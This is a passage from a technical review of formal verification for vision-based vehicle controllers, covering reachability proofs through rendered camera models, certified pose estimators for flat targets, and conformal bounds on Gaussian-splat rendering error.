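Unrolling makes the network deeper and often adds inputs. In the braking system, each image depends on four random inputs, so a three-step network has 12 random inputs plus the distance and speed. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to go beyond three steps. A geometric camera with fixed lighting has no random inputs, so the network's only inputs are the starting state, regardless of the number of steps. The network still gets deeper, because each step adds another copy of the full camera model and the controller.

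If the light stays constant during a run, one brightness variable shared by all steps is enough, and no new lighting input is needed at each step. Akinwande and colleagues let lighting and similar conditions change independently at every step, although they kept them constant within each run when they trained their generator. Their proof is sound for constant light, but it also has to cover light that changes from one image to the next.

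Because unrolling takes a lot of computation, Akinwande and colleagues try faster methods first. They simulate many trajectories from each cell to find unsafe cells, then bound the remaining cells one step at a time and split those that fail. They unroll the loop only for cells that still fail. If unrolling fails too, they carry the reachable set forwards to an intermediate step, compute the states from which the vehicle could still reach the unsafe set in the remaining time, and check that the two sets do not overlap. The shorter forward pass keeps the bounds tighter. If bounds grow by half at every step, 20 steps widen them by a factor of more than 3,000, but 10 steps by a factor of only 58. The backward set has errors of its own, so the gain depends on the system. On the colour version of the braking task, which had no previously reported results, the combined procedure decided over 80%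 of the states.

### Controllers in reconstructed scenes

No published proof yet seems to carry image bounds from a Gaussian splat or NeRF scene through a controller and its dynamics over several steps. All the parts exist, so the main obstacles are computation time and loose bounds. AbstractSplat took about two minutes to bound the images of the pine tree scene for a camera movement of 1 cm. At that rate, a 50-step flight would take almost two hours for one starting cube, even if the cube never had to be split. The bounds for splats are also looser than those for Estornell and colleagues' few layers, and the recursion shows how quickly loose image bounds can make the bounds on future states too loose to use.

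Work from 2026 uses splat scenes to keep robots safe in other ways. *PolyMerge* (2026) treats each blob as a solid ellipsoid, covers the ellipsoids with simpler flat-sided shapes, and steers the robot around them using a control barrier function. A control barrier function ψ depends on the state and is at least zero wherever the robot is safe. One example is the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The controller only chooses commands that keep ψ from becoming negative, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. *SplatCtrl* also builds a barrier function from a splat scene.

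These guarantees concern the shape of the scene. They need no bounds on images because the safety condition depends on the robot's position rather than on an image, so they do not apply to a network that steers from images. The ellipsoids also leave out part of each blob. In *PolyMerge*, their surface lies one standard deviation from the centre, where a blob still has 61% of its central opacity.

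*TAIL-Safe* (2026) comes closer to a vision-based loop. A robot arm's controller receives images rendered from a splat scene, and the program updates the positions of the tracked objects ten times per second. A second function, Q, scores how safe the situation is. The paper argues that small errors in the images, such as an object misplaced by less than 5 mm, cannot suddenly flip the safety verdict, because Q changes by at most 2.31 times the change in its input. However, 2.31 is only the largest ratio measured across tested pairs of inputs, and an untested pair could exceed it. Even if the constant is correct, a small error could flip the verdict when the score is close to the threshold.

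The arrangement would help a future proof because the controller's input comes from the renderer, whereas in most of the systems described so far the renderer only approximates the camera. Bounds computed by abstract rendering would cover the controller's actual images, provided the computation follows the same rendering steps and allows for errors in the tracked positions. The real camera would still matter because the tracking depends on it.

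## Training a pose estimator whose error can be proved

Carrying image bounds through a controller for many steps takes a lot of computation, and engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the controller. A modular design splits the controller into a pose estimator, which calculates the camera's pose from the image, and a control law, which calculates the action from that pose. The proof also has two parts. The first, which is the only one that involves images, shows that the estimated pose is always within some distance of the true one. The second shows that the control law keeps the vehicle safe for any error up to that distance.

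The geometric camera model also generates the images used to train and test the estimator, so the designer knows the exact pose for each image.

### A filter around an unproved network

In their 2023 work on landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry build a filter around the estimating network without verifying the network itself. They divide the states into cells and apply two tests to each cell. As in their earlier runway camera network, the coordinates are the projected end points of the runway lines.

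The first is a mask containing every pixel that the runway could light up for some state in the cell, and applying it deletes everything else in the image. (The printed formula multiplies the possible images together, which would keep only the pixels lit in all of them, but the method needs their union.) The second test checks whether what remains after masking is a line that is possible for that cell. It uses the Hough transform, which describes a straight line by its distance from the origin of the image and the angle of its perpendicular.

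The filter selects the cell that passes and gives the masked image to the network. If the network's estimate lies inside the cell, the filter keeps it. Otherwise, the filter returns the centre of the cell. The result is therefore always in the same cell as the true state. If each cell extends δ from its centre in each of the four coordinates, the two can differ by at most 2δ per coordinate, and so by at most √4 × 2δ = 4δ overall. Converting back to metres and radians gives the bound

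error ≤ 4 L_h δ,

where L_h is the largest ratio between a change in the state and the corresponding change in the image coordinates.

This ratio grows quickly with distance. With a focal length of 500 pixels and a 40 m wide runway, a one-pixel shift at the near end of an edge line corresponds to about 100 m of distance when the aircraft is 1,000 m away and about 900 m when it is 3,000 m away.

The guarantee also assumes that no other object in view looks like a runway, and that none lights a pixel inside the mask of the correct cell.

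Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel, and measured the true pose with a motion capture system. Altitude ranged from 0.8 to 1 m, distance from 1.6 to 1.8 m and pitch from 0.5 to 0.7 radians. They recorded 1,320 images and give the errors for two of them, 0.078 and 0.045, in a measure that mixes metres and radians. They write that both errors are below the bound, but they give no value for L_h. If the cells are cut directly in metres and radians, L_h is 1, and with their δ of 0.1 the bound is 0.4. No two states in the tested region are more than 0.35 apart, so any fixed guess within the region would satisfy that bound.

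### Drawing a flat target in three stages

In 2026, Santa Cruz and colleagues extended the idea to all six pose coordinates and to any flat target of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a set of runway markings. They described the target as a union of convex polygons in one plane, so a shape with notches or holes has to be cut into convex pieces first. Their model of a stop sign has eight pieces. They used the polygons and the camera's parameters to build a *geometric generative model*, a network-like program that draws the target from any pose.

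To draw an image, the model first projects every corner of every polygon with the pinhole equations. It then computes which pixels lie inside each polygon. Finally, it combines the polygons' images pixel by pixel, for example by adding them and capping the sum at 1.

The second stage uses cross products. For an edge from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) and a pixel at (q_x, q_y), it computes

C = (x₂ − x₁)(q_y − y₁) − (y₂ − y₁)(q_x − x₁).

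The sign of C shows which side of the edge the pixel is on. (The paper's expanded version of C has the wrong sign on the constant term.) The pixel is inside a convex polygon if C has the same sign for every edge, which is true exactly when the sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum.

For a triangle with corners (2, 2), (8, 2) and (5, 8), the three values at pixel (5, 4) are 12, 12 and 12. Their plain sum and the sum of their absolute values are both 36, so the pixel lights up. At pixel (8, 6), the values are 24, −12 and 24. The plain sum is still 36, but the absolute values add up to 60, so the pixel stays dark.

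The experiments use two targets. One is a 14 by 16 inch slow-vehicle sign, a triangle with its corners cut off, drawn as 2 polygons with 9 corners in total. The other is a small copy of standard runway markings, drawn as 19 polygons with 76 corners in total. Drawing one 640 by 480 pixel image takes 3.5 milliseconds for the sign and 31 for the runway markings. Drawing has to be fast because certification needs millions of images.

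### Poses that look the same

No estimator can distinguish two poses that produce the same image. If such poses are a distance D apart, any answer is wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore require the target to be δ-identifiable, which means that two poses with the same image are never more than δ apart. (This δ is not the cell size in the 2023 method.) They cannot require every pose to have its own image, because a camera can produce only finitely many images and there are infinitely many poses.

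A symmetric object can violate the condition. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees in its own plane. If the allowed range runs from −60 to 60 degrees, its two ends give identical images, so even the best estimator can be wrong by 60 degrees. Limiting the range to ±50 degrees removes the problem, because no two angles in it are 120 degrees apart.

Distance creates ambiguity even without symmetry about the viewing axis. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 533 pixels views a square sign with 40 cm sides, turned 20 degrees to one side. At 1 m, the sign's nearer edge is 229 pixels tall and its farther edge 200, so the direction of the turn is obvious. At 10 m, the edges are 21.5 and 21.2 pixels tall. Turning the sign 20 degrees the other way moves each corner by less than 0.15 pixels both horizontally and vertically, so the two images can easily be identical.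 The two angles differ by 40 degrees, so δ must be at least 40 degrees at this range.

Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate δ by drawing the target from every pose on a grid and looking for identical images. They found none for either target and set δ to zero. But neighbouring poses on the grid are 50 mm or 5 degrees apart, and between them there are always closer poses that share an image. The search can therefore prove that a target is ambiguous, but not that it is unambiguous. They also suggest a calculation from the derivatives of the projection that could give a real upper limit on δ, but they do not use it.

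### The error bound and its terms

The estimator trains on random poses and the images that the model draws from them. Its designers then test it on a grid that covers the whole pose region, and combine the result with limits on how much can change between grid points:

error ≤ (δ + η)(L◁ L▷ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid, and η is the grid step. L◁ is the Lipschitz constant of the drawing model, a limit on how much the image can change per unit change in pose. L▷ is the Lipschitz constant of the estimator, a limit on how much the estimate can change per unit of image distance. Image distance is the square root of the number of pixels that differ.

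The true pose is within η of the nearest grid pose. The images at the two poses differ by at most L◁η, so the estimates differ by at most L▷L◁η. The error at the grid pose is at most ε. Adding these gives the bound without δ. The published proof also includes δ, but a target with ambiguous poses already makes ε or the change between grid points large.

To keep L▷ small, Santa Cruz and colleagues clip the estimator's weights to between −0.05 and 0.05 during training and penalise sensitivity. They set L◁ to 1, so the position bound for the sign is 50 × (0.1651 + 1) + 375.4 ≈ 434 mm.

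| | Sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Poses on the grid | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Distance from camera | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Largest position error on the grid | 375 mm | 1,963 mm |
| Published position bound | 434 mm | 2,033 mm |
| Largest rotation error on the grid | 16.0° | 24.5° |
| Published rotation bound | 21.8° | 31.5° |

The bounds for the runway markings are too loose to be useful. A program that ignores the image and always guesses the centre of the pose region is never wrong by more than about 1,640 mm and 20 degrees. The estimator does far better on most images, with median errors of 128 mm and 2.5 degrees, but a proof has to cover the worst case. The bounds for the sign are informative, because a fixed guess there could be wrong by about 816 mm and 45 degrees.

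Classical methods calculate the pose from matched points on the target and in the image. IPPE, one such method for flat targets, had median errors of 3.8 mm and 0.73 degrees on 20,000 drawn images of the sign, compared with 57 mm and 1.7 degrees for the trained estimator. But IPPE found an acceptable pose for only 86% of the images, and its largest rotation error was 79 degrees, because the corners of a symmetric sign can be matched in several equally good ways. The trained estimator returned a pose for every image, and its rotation error never exceeded 11.5 degrees in this sample.

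### Why the published bound is not yet a proof

The constant L◁ does not exist for a camera that draws black-or-white pixels. Two different images differ by at least one pixel, so their distance is at least 1. If L◁ were 1 per millimetre, two poses less than a millimetre apart would have to give the same image. Moving through the whole pose region in half-millimetre steps would then never change the image. The same argument works for any finite L◁ with small enough steps.

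A value of 1 is also too low as a rough average. At a distance of 1 m, the sign is about 190 pixels tall. If the sign is solid, moving the camera 25 mm sideways shifts it by 13 columns and switches about 5,000 pixels. The resulting image distance is 71, but a constant of 1 allows at most 25.

The value L▷ = 0.1651 also seems too small for the error bound. Two images of 640 by 480 pixels are at most √307,200 ≈ 554 apart, so if the constant is in millimetres, all of the estimator's estimates would lie within 92 mm of each other. They have to vary by at least 248 mm to keep the error below 376 mm over distances from 0.5 to 1.5 m. The constant is probably in the network's scaled units, in which case the calculation in millimetres needs a conversion factor.

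The argument is easy to repair because it doesn't need L◁. For each grid cell, one can compute an interval image and count the undecided pixels. If there are m of them, the image changes by at most √m within the cell, and

error ≤ ε + η + L▷ √m

is a valid bound, provided L▷ has the right units. It will probably be looser than the published one, since m can run to thousands of pixels.

### A budget for wrong pixels

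Santa Cruz and colleagues allow for noise by assuming that at most n pixels have the wrong value. The image then changes by at most √n, and the error bound grows by L▷√n, so quadrupling n only doubles the increase. The bound holds whether the wrong pixels are scattered at random or clustered along one edge of the sign, which suits event cameras, whose noise tends to have structure. A large object in front of the target or a sudden change in lighting will usually corrupt more than n pixels, and the bound then no longer applies.

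The estimator returns a pose even for an image without the target, so the method also needs a detector. The detector draws the target from each pose in a fine grid covering the error bound around the estimate, and reports the target as present if a drawing matches the image. If the image is noisy, a matching drawing may differ from it by up to the noise budget. An exact match shows that the target can produce the image. A failed search is less conclusive, because the proof that the grid finds every possible image uses L◁ again, and the grid can miss an image that occurs only in a tiny gap between its poses.

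The search can also be impractically large. A grid with 1 mm and 1 degree spacing over the sign's published error bounds has about 15 trillion poses, and rendering them at 3.5 milliseconds each would take more than 1,600 years. Using small cells and varying fewer coordinates makes the search manageable.

Cells also help with clutter. As in the 2023 method, each cell has a mask of all pixels that the target could light from that cell. The program applies each mask to the image, runs the detector on each result and returns all the poses it finds. If the clutter inside the correct mask stays within the noise budget, the correct pose is among them, subject to the same gap in the proof. Smaller cells have smaller masks, which let less clutter through, but more cells are needed. Clutter in this model can only add lit pixels, so the noise budget also has to cover any pixels lost when an object hides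 part of the target.

Santa Cruz and colleagues promise a single answer if the mask contains no clutter and a masked image from one cell never matches an image from another. Neighbouring cells generally violate the second condition, because two almost identical poses on either side of their boundary usually give the same image. A controller should therefore be able to handle several candidates near a boundary.

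### Tests with the event camera

The event camera has 640 by 480 pixels. To obtain a black-or-white image, Santa Cruz and colleagues collect events into 100-millisecond frames, average ten frames, apply a brightness threshold and delete small specks. If the ten frames do not overlap, each image covers one second, during which an aircraft landing at 25 metres per second travels 25 metres.

The sign's corners in drawn and recorded images, compared at several poses, were up to about 3 pixels apart at full resolution and less than 1 pixel apart at low resolution. Shifting a 190-pixel sign by 3 pixels changes more than 1,100 pixels, so the noise budget would have to cover that many changed pixels for this mismatch alone.

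The test with clutter uses the runway markings, with the same pose region, 27 cells and 1,320 frames as in 2023. Only three of the six coordinates vary. In the twelve frames the paper shows, the filter removes the clutter and the error is within the bound. Excluding the detector's search, running the estimator on all 27 masked images takes 4.2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 40 milliseconds between frames.

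### Pose sets without a trained estimator

Ladner and colleagues use the same kind of target but need no estimator and no Lipschitz constants. They divide the pose region into boxes and compute, for each box, every pixel the target could light. When an image arrives, the program discards each box whose poses could not have produced it. It then shrinks the remaining boxes by working back from bounds on the corner positions to bounds on the pose.

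The 2 m wide sign, viewed from a distance Z of 10 to 20 m, illustrates the second step. Its width in pixels lies between 141.4 − 5Z and 150 − 5Z. If its width in the image is between 79 and 81 pixels, the lower line gives Z ≥ 12.1 m and the upper line gives Z ≤ 14.2 m, a range that contains the exact one of 12.3 to 12.7 m. The method does this for all corners and all six coordinates at once, and returns a set of poses that must contain the true one.

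In 100 simulated views of a runway at 200 by 200 pixels, the set always contained the true pose. With the painted number 30 as the target, the set took up 0.16% of the pose region's volume on average and took 2.8 seconds per image to compute. Because a pose has six dimensions, a set of this volume must still span at least a third of the range of some coordinate (0.34⁶ ≈ 0.0016). The sets were larger at long range, where many poses look alike.

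Ladner and colleagues also tested 138 event-camera images of a slow-vehicle sign, allowing for noise in up to 1% of the pixels (3,072). All the sets contained the true pose. They covered 5.5% of the volume for raw images and 1.2% after simple noise removal. The noise model makes one stricter assumption, that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges.

### When a condition fails

All these guarantees depend on a calibrated camera, a flat target of known shape that is completely in view, an image with only black and white pixels, and noise within the budget. If the real focal length is 2.5% longer than the assumed one, the target looks 2.5% larger, and an otherwise perfect estimator places it about 2.5% too close, which is an error of about 25 m at a distance of 1,000 m. The proved bound does not include this error.

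If part of the target leaves the image, the estimator receives an image unlike any in its training or its test grid, but it still returns a pose. The detector will usually reject such an image, though it will also reject a correct image with too much noise. When the detector rejects an image, the vehicle needs a safe action that doesn't depend on the camera, such as aborting the landing. A poor brightness threshold can be harder to notice, because if it thickens every painted line by a pixel, the result may still look like a valid image from a closer pose.

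### From pose error to a controller proof

Suppose a vehicle is x metres to the side of its path, and the estimator reports x + e, where the error e is never larger than E in size. The control law moves the vehicle back by half the reported distance, so

x′ = x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e,

and therefore |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5E. Take E = 0.43 m, roughly the published bound for the sign. From 2 m away, the vehicle is at most 1.22 m from the path after one step, 0.82 m after two and 0.43 m, to the nearest centimetre, after ten. It can never be guaranteed to get closer than E, however long it runs. But unlike the bounds that treat state and action as separate ranges, this one does not grow, and it takes a line of arithmetic instead of hours of image analysis.

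The error bound applies only to poses in the certified region, so the proof must also show that the vehicle stays there. The region for the sign extends 0.45 m to each side of the path. From anywhere inside it, the vehicle's next position is at most 0.225 + 0.217 = 0.442 m from the path, so the vehicle stays just inside. The region for the runway markings extends 0.6 m to each side, but with E = 2.03 m the next position can be 1.3 m from the path, so the proof fails after one step.

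Analysing realistic dynamics requires a reachability tool. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) uses Verse to analyse a small aircraft that lands vertically. In a scenario with uncertain starting states and a landing pad detected by vision, the reachable set avoids all obstacles. The researchers removed by hand some instances that did not reflect the real vehicle's behaviour. A certified pose estimator could give such an analysis proven bounds on the error in the pad's position.

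Combining images over time can narrow the range of possible distances. If the motion model places the vehicle between 1.0 and 1.6 m from its path, and the next estimate is 0.8 m with an error of up to 0.43 m, the true distance must be between 1.0 and 1.23 m. Santa Cruz and colleagues propose this use of their bounds but leave the analysis over several images to future work.

The modular proof ignores how the error depends on the pose. Suppose the estimator always overstates the sideways distance by 20%. Within 2 m of the path, the error is at most 0.4 m, so the modular proof can only show that the vehicle ends up within 0.4 m of the path. The vehicle actually converges to the path, because x′ = x − 0.5 × 1.2x = 0.4x. An end-to-end analysis could prove this because it follows the actual error at each pose. Bounding the error separately in smaller regions brings the modular result closer to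 the end-to-end one, especially if the estimator is more accurate near the target.

The modular route also requires a controller that takes an explicit pose as input, so it cannot certify an existing network that turns pixels directly into steering commands. But in a new system, engineers can change the control law without analysing the images again, as long as the vehicle stays in the region where the pose error has a proved bound.

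## Judging whether the proof applies to the real camera

A closed-loop proof applies to a real flight if, at every step, the camera's image lies in the abstract image that the verifier analysed for that step. The network's action is then within the computed range. If the model of the dynamics is also right, the next state is in the next reachable set, and the same argument applies to the next image. If even one pixel is outside its bounds, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it.

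The real image doesn't have to match the rendering exactly, because a verifier can enlarge the abstract image to allow for known differences. It can add a scene parameter, which is an extra input with a stated range, or a pixel margin, which widens the bounds on each pixel separately. A scene parameter can give tighter bounds, but a margin works even if nobody knows what causes the difference. Suppose the light can vary by 10% either way, and a neuron subtracts a pixel with brightness 0.5 from one with brightness 0.6. If a single parameter between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplies both pixels, the difference lies between 0.09 and 0.11. With separate margins of 0.05 and 0.06, it lies between −0.01 and 0.21, so the bounds no longer show which pixel is brighter.

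### Differences between the scene and its model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Novel Views in Gaussian Splatting* (Gottwald, Heinert and Rottmann, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of reconstruction error. A rendering error is a wrong colour in the image, and a depth error is a blob in the wrong place. Blobs often miss the real surfaces even when the images look right. Suppose a mark on a wall is 10 m away, and the reconstruction puts it at 9 m on the same line of sight. The image from the original spot is correct. If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels then moves 1 m sideways, the real mark shifts by 50 pixels and the modelled one by almost 56. A colour margin that covers this difference must equal the full contrast between the mark and the wall. Letting the depth vary as a parameter gives tighter bounds, but only if a few parameters can describe the errors of many blobs, such as one depth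 parameter for the whole wall.

If no photograph shows a surface, nothing constrains its colour in the model. The proof must then allow any colour there or exclude the poses from which the surface is visible. Gottwald and colleagues predict where the model's images will be inaccurate. For each blob, they store how visible it was in the training photographs and how large the errors were in the pixels it contributed to. They render these values as 13 maps and use held-out photographs to train a regression model that predicts the error at each pixel from the maps. The predictions correlate well with the true errors, so they are a good guide to where more photographs are needed, but a proof cannot use them as error margins because they are not upper bounds.

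Some effects of light and weather fit into a few parameters. A constant colour difference between renderer and camera is the easiest. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) removes most of it by photographing a scene from fixed cameras, rendering the same views, and fitting a colour transformation to the pairs. Whatever difference remains has to go into the margin. Uniform fog needs one parameter k, because it changes the colour c of a surface at distance d to

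c e^(−kd) + c_fog (1 − e^(−kd)).

This function is smooth, so linear bounds suit it, but as k grows all images approach the same grey and the proof eventually fails for any controller. Moving shadows need a light source in the scene model, and neither fixed-colour triangles nor ordinary splats include one. Raindrops on the lens can appear anywhere in the image and are better treated as a condition in which the vehicle must not rely on the proof.

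Mitra and colleagues describe a search for the conditions a system can tolerate. The search starts with a large set of conditions, fits bounds on the perception error to data from them, and tries to prove safety with those bounds. If the proof fails, it shrinks the set and tries again, always keeping in the set one nominal condition in which the system works. One group used it to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for automated landing. With a geometric camera, the same search could set the ranges of the scene parameters.

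Moving objects are harder to handle because their positions become part of the state. They can be rendered, since *Habitat-GS* (2026), a navigation simulator, notes that researchers have extended Gaussian splatting to dynamic scenes. But after five seconds, a pedestrian who walks at up to 2 m/s can be anywhere within 10 m of the starting point, and the abstract image has to cover all those positions. If an object is missing from the model, a margin would have to allow any colour at every pixel where the object might appear. If a truck could be anywhere on the runway, every runway pixel could be any colour, and the controller would have no usable information for steering.

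### Differences between the camera and its model

Lens distortion moves a point at distance r from the image centre to a distance of about r(1 + κr²), with r measured in focal lengths. If κ = −0.1 and the focal length is 500 pixels, a point 250 pixels from the centre moves inwards by about 6 pixels, while a point 50 pixels from the centre hardly moves. Straight lines near the border therefore look curved. Linear bound propagation can handle this polynomial, so the proof can cover a range of values for κ. Software can also correct the distortion before the network receives the image, and the proof then only has to cover the remaining error.

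Calibration errors are also better modeled as parameters than covered by a pixel margin. Mounting a camera half a degree off shifts the whole image by more than 4 pixels, which is too much for a useful margin. A verifier can instead add the mounting error to the camera's pose. Because the error is constant during a flight, one variable shared by all steps is enough, as with constant light.

Motion blur occurs because a moving camera averages the light from all the poses it passes through during an exposure. *GaussGym* (2025), a simulator for training walking robots, imitates it by blending a few frames shifted along the camera's velocity. A proof that uses interval images can account for blur by extending the set of poses to cover the whole exposure, which adds 25 cm at 25 metres per second and an exposure of 10 milliseconds. Each pixel of the blurred image lies between its smallest and largest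 values over those poses, so the interval image contains the blurred image. This does not work for image-invariant regions, because blending the images of two regions produces a third image that the network has not processed.

Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of the image one after another. If this takes 20 milliseconds and the camera turns at 30 degrees per second, the headings for the first and last rows differ by 0.6 degrees, and vertical posts appear to lean by about 5 pixels. An interval image for all poses during the readout covers this distortion because it bounds each pixel separately. Linear bounds that describe all pixels in terms of one common pose do not cover it unless the verifier adds each row's delay as an input. With blur or a rolling shutter, the image depends on speed as well as pose, so the proof also needs limits on how fast the camera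 moves and turns.

Rounding errors are tiny where the renderer is smooth. Single-precision arithmetic rounds each result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. If 10,000 such errors add up, the brightness changes by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of the step between two of a camera's 256 levels. In half precision, the same worst-case sum is larger than the whole brightness range, so it is too large to use as an error margin. Rounding can also reverse a comparison, such as which of two blobs is nearer, and the bounds must then include both outcomes. The verifier also has to round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up, or a proof that succeeds by a very small amount may be wrong.

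### Measuring the colour error of a splat scene

Few of these causes have a known range, so someone has to compare renderings with photographs. *QuantileGS* does this for splat scenes using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on held-out data into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. A pixel's error is the average difference between its rendered and photographed values over the three colour channels.

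The method divides the photographs into three groups. The first trains the splat scene, which then stays fixed, and two extra numbers for each blob. Blending these numbers like colours gives two predictions for each pixel, a median error and an error that 90% of cases should not exceed. The second group corrects the upper prediction. For each calibration pixel, the method computes

score = (true error − upper prediction) / (upper prediction − median prediction),

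with a small minimum value for the denominator. It sorts the n scores and takes number ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If this score is 1.5 and a new pixel has a median prediction of 0.03 and an upper prediction of 0.05, the corrected bound is 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.08. The third group of photographs tests the result.

The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the new pixel's score is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 scores, there is at least a 90% probability that it is no larger than the selected score. This requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Pixels from one photograph share its exposure and blur, so overexposure can cause errors in thousands of them at once. *QuantileGS* proves exchangeability from assumptions about how errors vary between pixels, and states that keeping the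 groups of photographs separate does not establish these assumptions.

| Dataset | Scenes | Coverage before | Coverage after | Mean bound before | Mean bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 8 | 69.6% | 89.6% | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 9 | 80.1% | 92.1% | 0.051 | 0.093 |
| LF | 4 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.068 | 0.069 |

Calibration clearly helps on the first two datasets, but coverage stays below 90% in six of the eight LLFF scenes and is 84.6% in the worst one. Requiring 95% coverage on Mip-NeRF 360 raises the mean bound to 0.138.

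These bounds are wide for a verifier. An average error of 0.093 over three channels allows an error of 0.279 in one channel if the other two are exact. A separate margin for each channel would therefore have to be more than a quarter of the brightness range in both directions. Limiting the sum of the three errors gives a tighter bound, which linear constraints can express.

*QuantileGS* can carry its bounds over to a smaller scene, which could be useful for verification. If the original rendering is within 0.09 of the photograph and a simplified rendering is within 0.02 of the original, the simplified one is within 0.11 of the photograph. Removing 90% of the blobs and retraining the rest raised the mean bound on Mip-NeRF 360 only from 0.093 to 0.116. AbstractSplat compares every pair of blobs, which would take about a hundredth of the work in the smaller scene. But a proof would need a bound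 on the difference between the two renderings over the whole set of poses, and *QuantileGS* computes it one view at a time.

### From pixels to whole images

If each pixel falls within its bounds 90% of the time, an 80 by 80 image has an average of 640 of its 6,400 pixels outside their bounds. The proof applies to an image only if every pixel is within its bounds. If the pixels were independent, the chance of this would be 0.9^6,400, or about 10⁻²⁹³. Errors in real images cluster, which raises the chance. In the most favourable case, all the misses fall in the same 10% of images, and the other 90% are completely within bounds. Per-pixel coverage of 90% is therefore compatible with anything from 0% to 90% coverage of whole images.

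*View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chu, Pan and Shi, 2026) measured part of this gap on 13 real scenes. It counts an image as covered if at least 90% of its pixels are within their bounds. Calibrating on pooled pixels covered 89.9% of pixels but only 61.4% of images. Calibrating on whole images raised image coverage to about 92%. Each calibration photograph gets one score, the smallest factor by which its predicted error bounds must be multiplied to cover 90% of its pixels, and the method selects a score from the sorted list as before. Scaling the bounds to the predicted difficulty of each view and pixel also made them 22% narrower than bounds of constant width.

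An image can count as covered and still have 640 pixels, or 10% of the image, outside the bounds. A verifier could allow for a set number of such pixels, but 10% is a lot. Chu and colleagues' method can also require every pixel to be covered. A photograph's score then depends on its worst pixel, so one shiny spot or misplaced edge can widen the bounds for every pixel.

The number of calibration photographs limits the probability that this method can guarantee. Covering 90% of images takes at least 9 photographs, 95% takes 19, and 99.9% takes 999. With fewer, the only valid bound is infinite.

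### From one image to a flight

If a proof relies on bounds like these, its conclusion is probabilistic, even though every step inside the model is certain. The vehicle is safe as long as every image stays within the bounds, so the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most the chance that some image falls outside them. As with smoothing certificates, the chances add up over a flight. If each of 200 images has a 0.1% chance of falling outside the bounds, the total can reach 20%. Reducing the total to 1% by calibrating on single images would require a chance of only 0.005% per image, which takes at least 19,999 calibration photographs.

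Treating a whole flight as one observation takes less data. A flight's score is the largest factor that any pixel in any of its images requires. The largest score among 99 recorded flights gives bounds that cover all images of a new flight with a probability of at least 99%. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and about one in 20 such sets will give bounds that cover less than 97% of future flights. Each recording also needs an accurate measurement of the camera's pose to determine which rendering to compare it with.

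Calibration and flight must also involve the same mix of poses. For example, the bounds might hold for all 90 calibration photographs taken far from the runway and none of the 10 taken close to it. Coverage would be 90%, but every landing would end with images outside the bounds. Even with the right mix, the guarantee is only an average over poses, and the controller may steer towards poses where the bounds fail. Recording the calibration flights with the final controller avoids most of this problem, but retraining the controller changes its flight paths, so new recordings are needed.

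The published coverage figures do not measure the effect of such a change in camera poses. *QuantileGS* uses every eighth photograph of each LLFF and Mip-NeRF 360 scene for testing, and Chu and colleagues repeatedly divide the same held-out views into calibration and test sets. In both cases, the test poses resemble the calibration poses more closely than the poses along a vehicle's flight path might.

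### Checkable assumptions or measured error rates

Researchers disagree about whether explicit camera models are worth the effort. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write that detailed models of particular vision systems, such as landing cameras, have "limited expressiveness" and do not generalise to real-world systems. Mitra and colleagues are more favourable, writing that more accurate models of the camera and environment can provide a higher level of assurance but need to include uncertainty. Sayan Mitra is an author of both papers and of the 2025 paper on AbstractRender, so the two positions don't come from separate groups of researchers.

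Peper and colleagues model how often the perception system makes each error, instead of modeling the image. Their running example is a car in a valley that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from images. They divide the states into 37 × 29 = 1,073 cells and the position errors into 11 classes. From recorded runs, they compute a confidence interval for the probability of each error in each cell. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of success that these intervals allow. The result combines a confidence level with a minimum success rate, for example 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs succeed.

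For a new environment, they collect new runs and calculate, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. They report that this score reliably separates familiar environments from changed ones. Their overall score is the median over all cells, because cells with little data would lower the minimum. But almost half the cells can score below the median, and a vehicle may spend most of its time in those cells. The printed algorithm also adjusts its intervals for the 11 error classes but not for the 1,073 cells. At 95% confidence per cell, about 54 cells could have a wrong interval. Adjusting for the number of cells would fix this but widen the intervals.

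Measured error rates include causes nobody has thought of, which is the main argument for using them. If glare confuses the network in 2% of the recorded images, the statistics include those errors even if nobody has modeled glare. A scene model leaves out whatever its designers did not list, and they cannot list everything that might appear on a public road. But after 3,000 landings without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, and only for the conditions in which those landings took place. Showing a rate below one in a million this way takes about three million landings.

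Engineers can check explicit assumptions one at a time, before and during a flight. Mitra and colleagues describe tools that monitor the operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed for. Some of these conditions, such as the exact positions of other vehicles, are impossible to measure on board. Torfah and colleagues therefore train a monitor that uses only measurable quantities to predict whether the system is about to leave its domain. They tested it on autonomous driving and aircraft taxiing.

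A vehicle could even test the premise of a geometric proof while operating. It would use a second position source, such as satellite navigation, to find its current region, retrieve the stored interval image for that region, and compare it with the camera image pixel by pixel. If every pixel is within bounds, the proof covers this image whatever the weather or the state of the lens. An image with a truck on the runway would usually fail the test, and the aircraft would abort the landing. The drawbacks are false alarms, which are more frequent with tight bounds, and dependence on the second position source. A less accurate source requires larger regions and therefore wider bounds.

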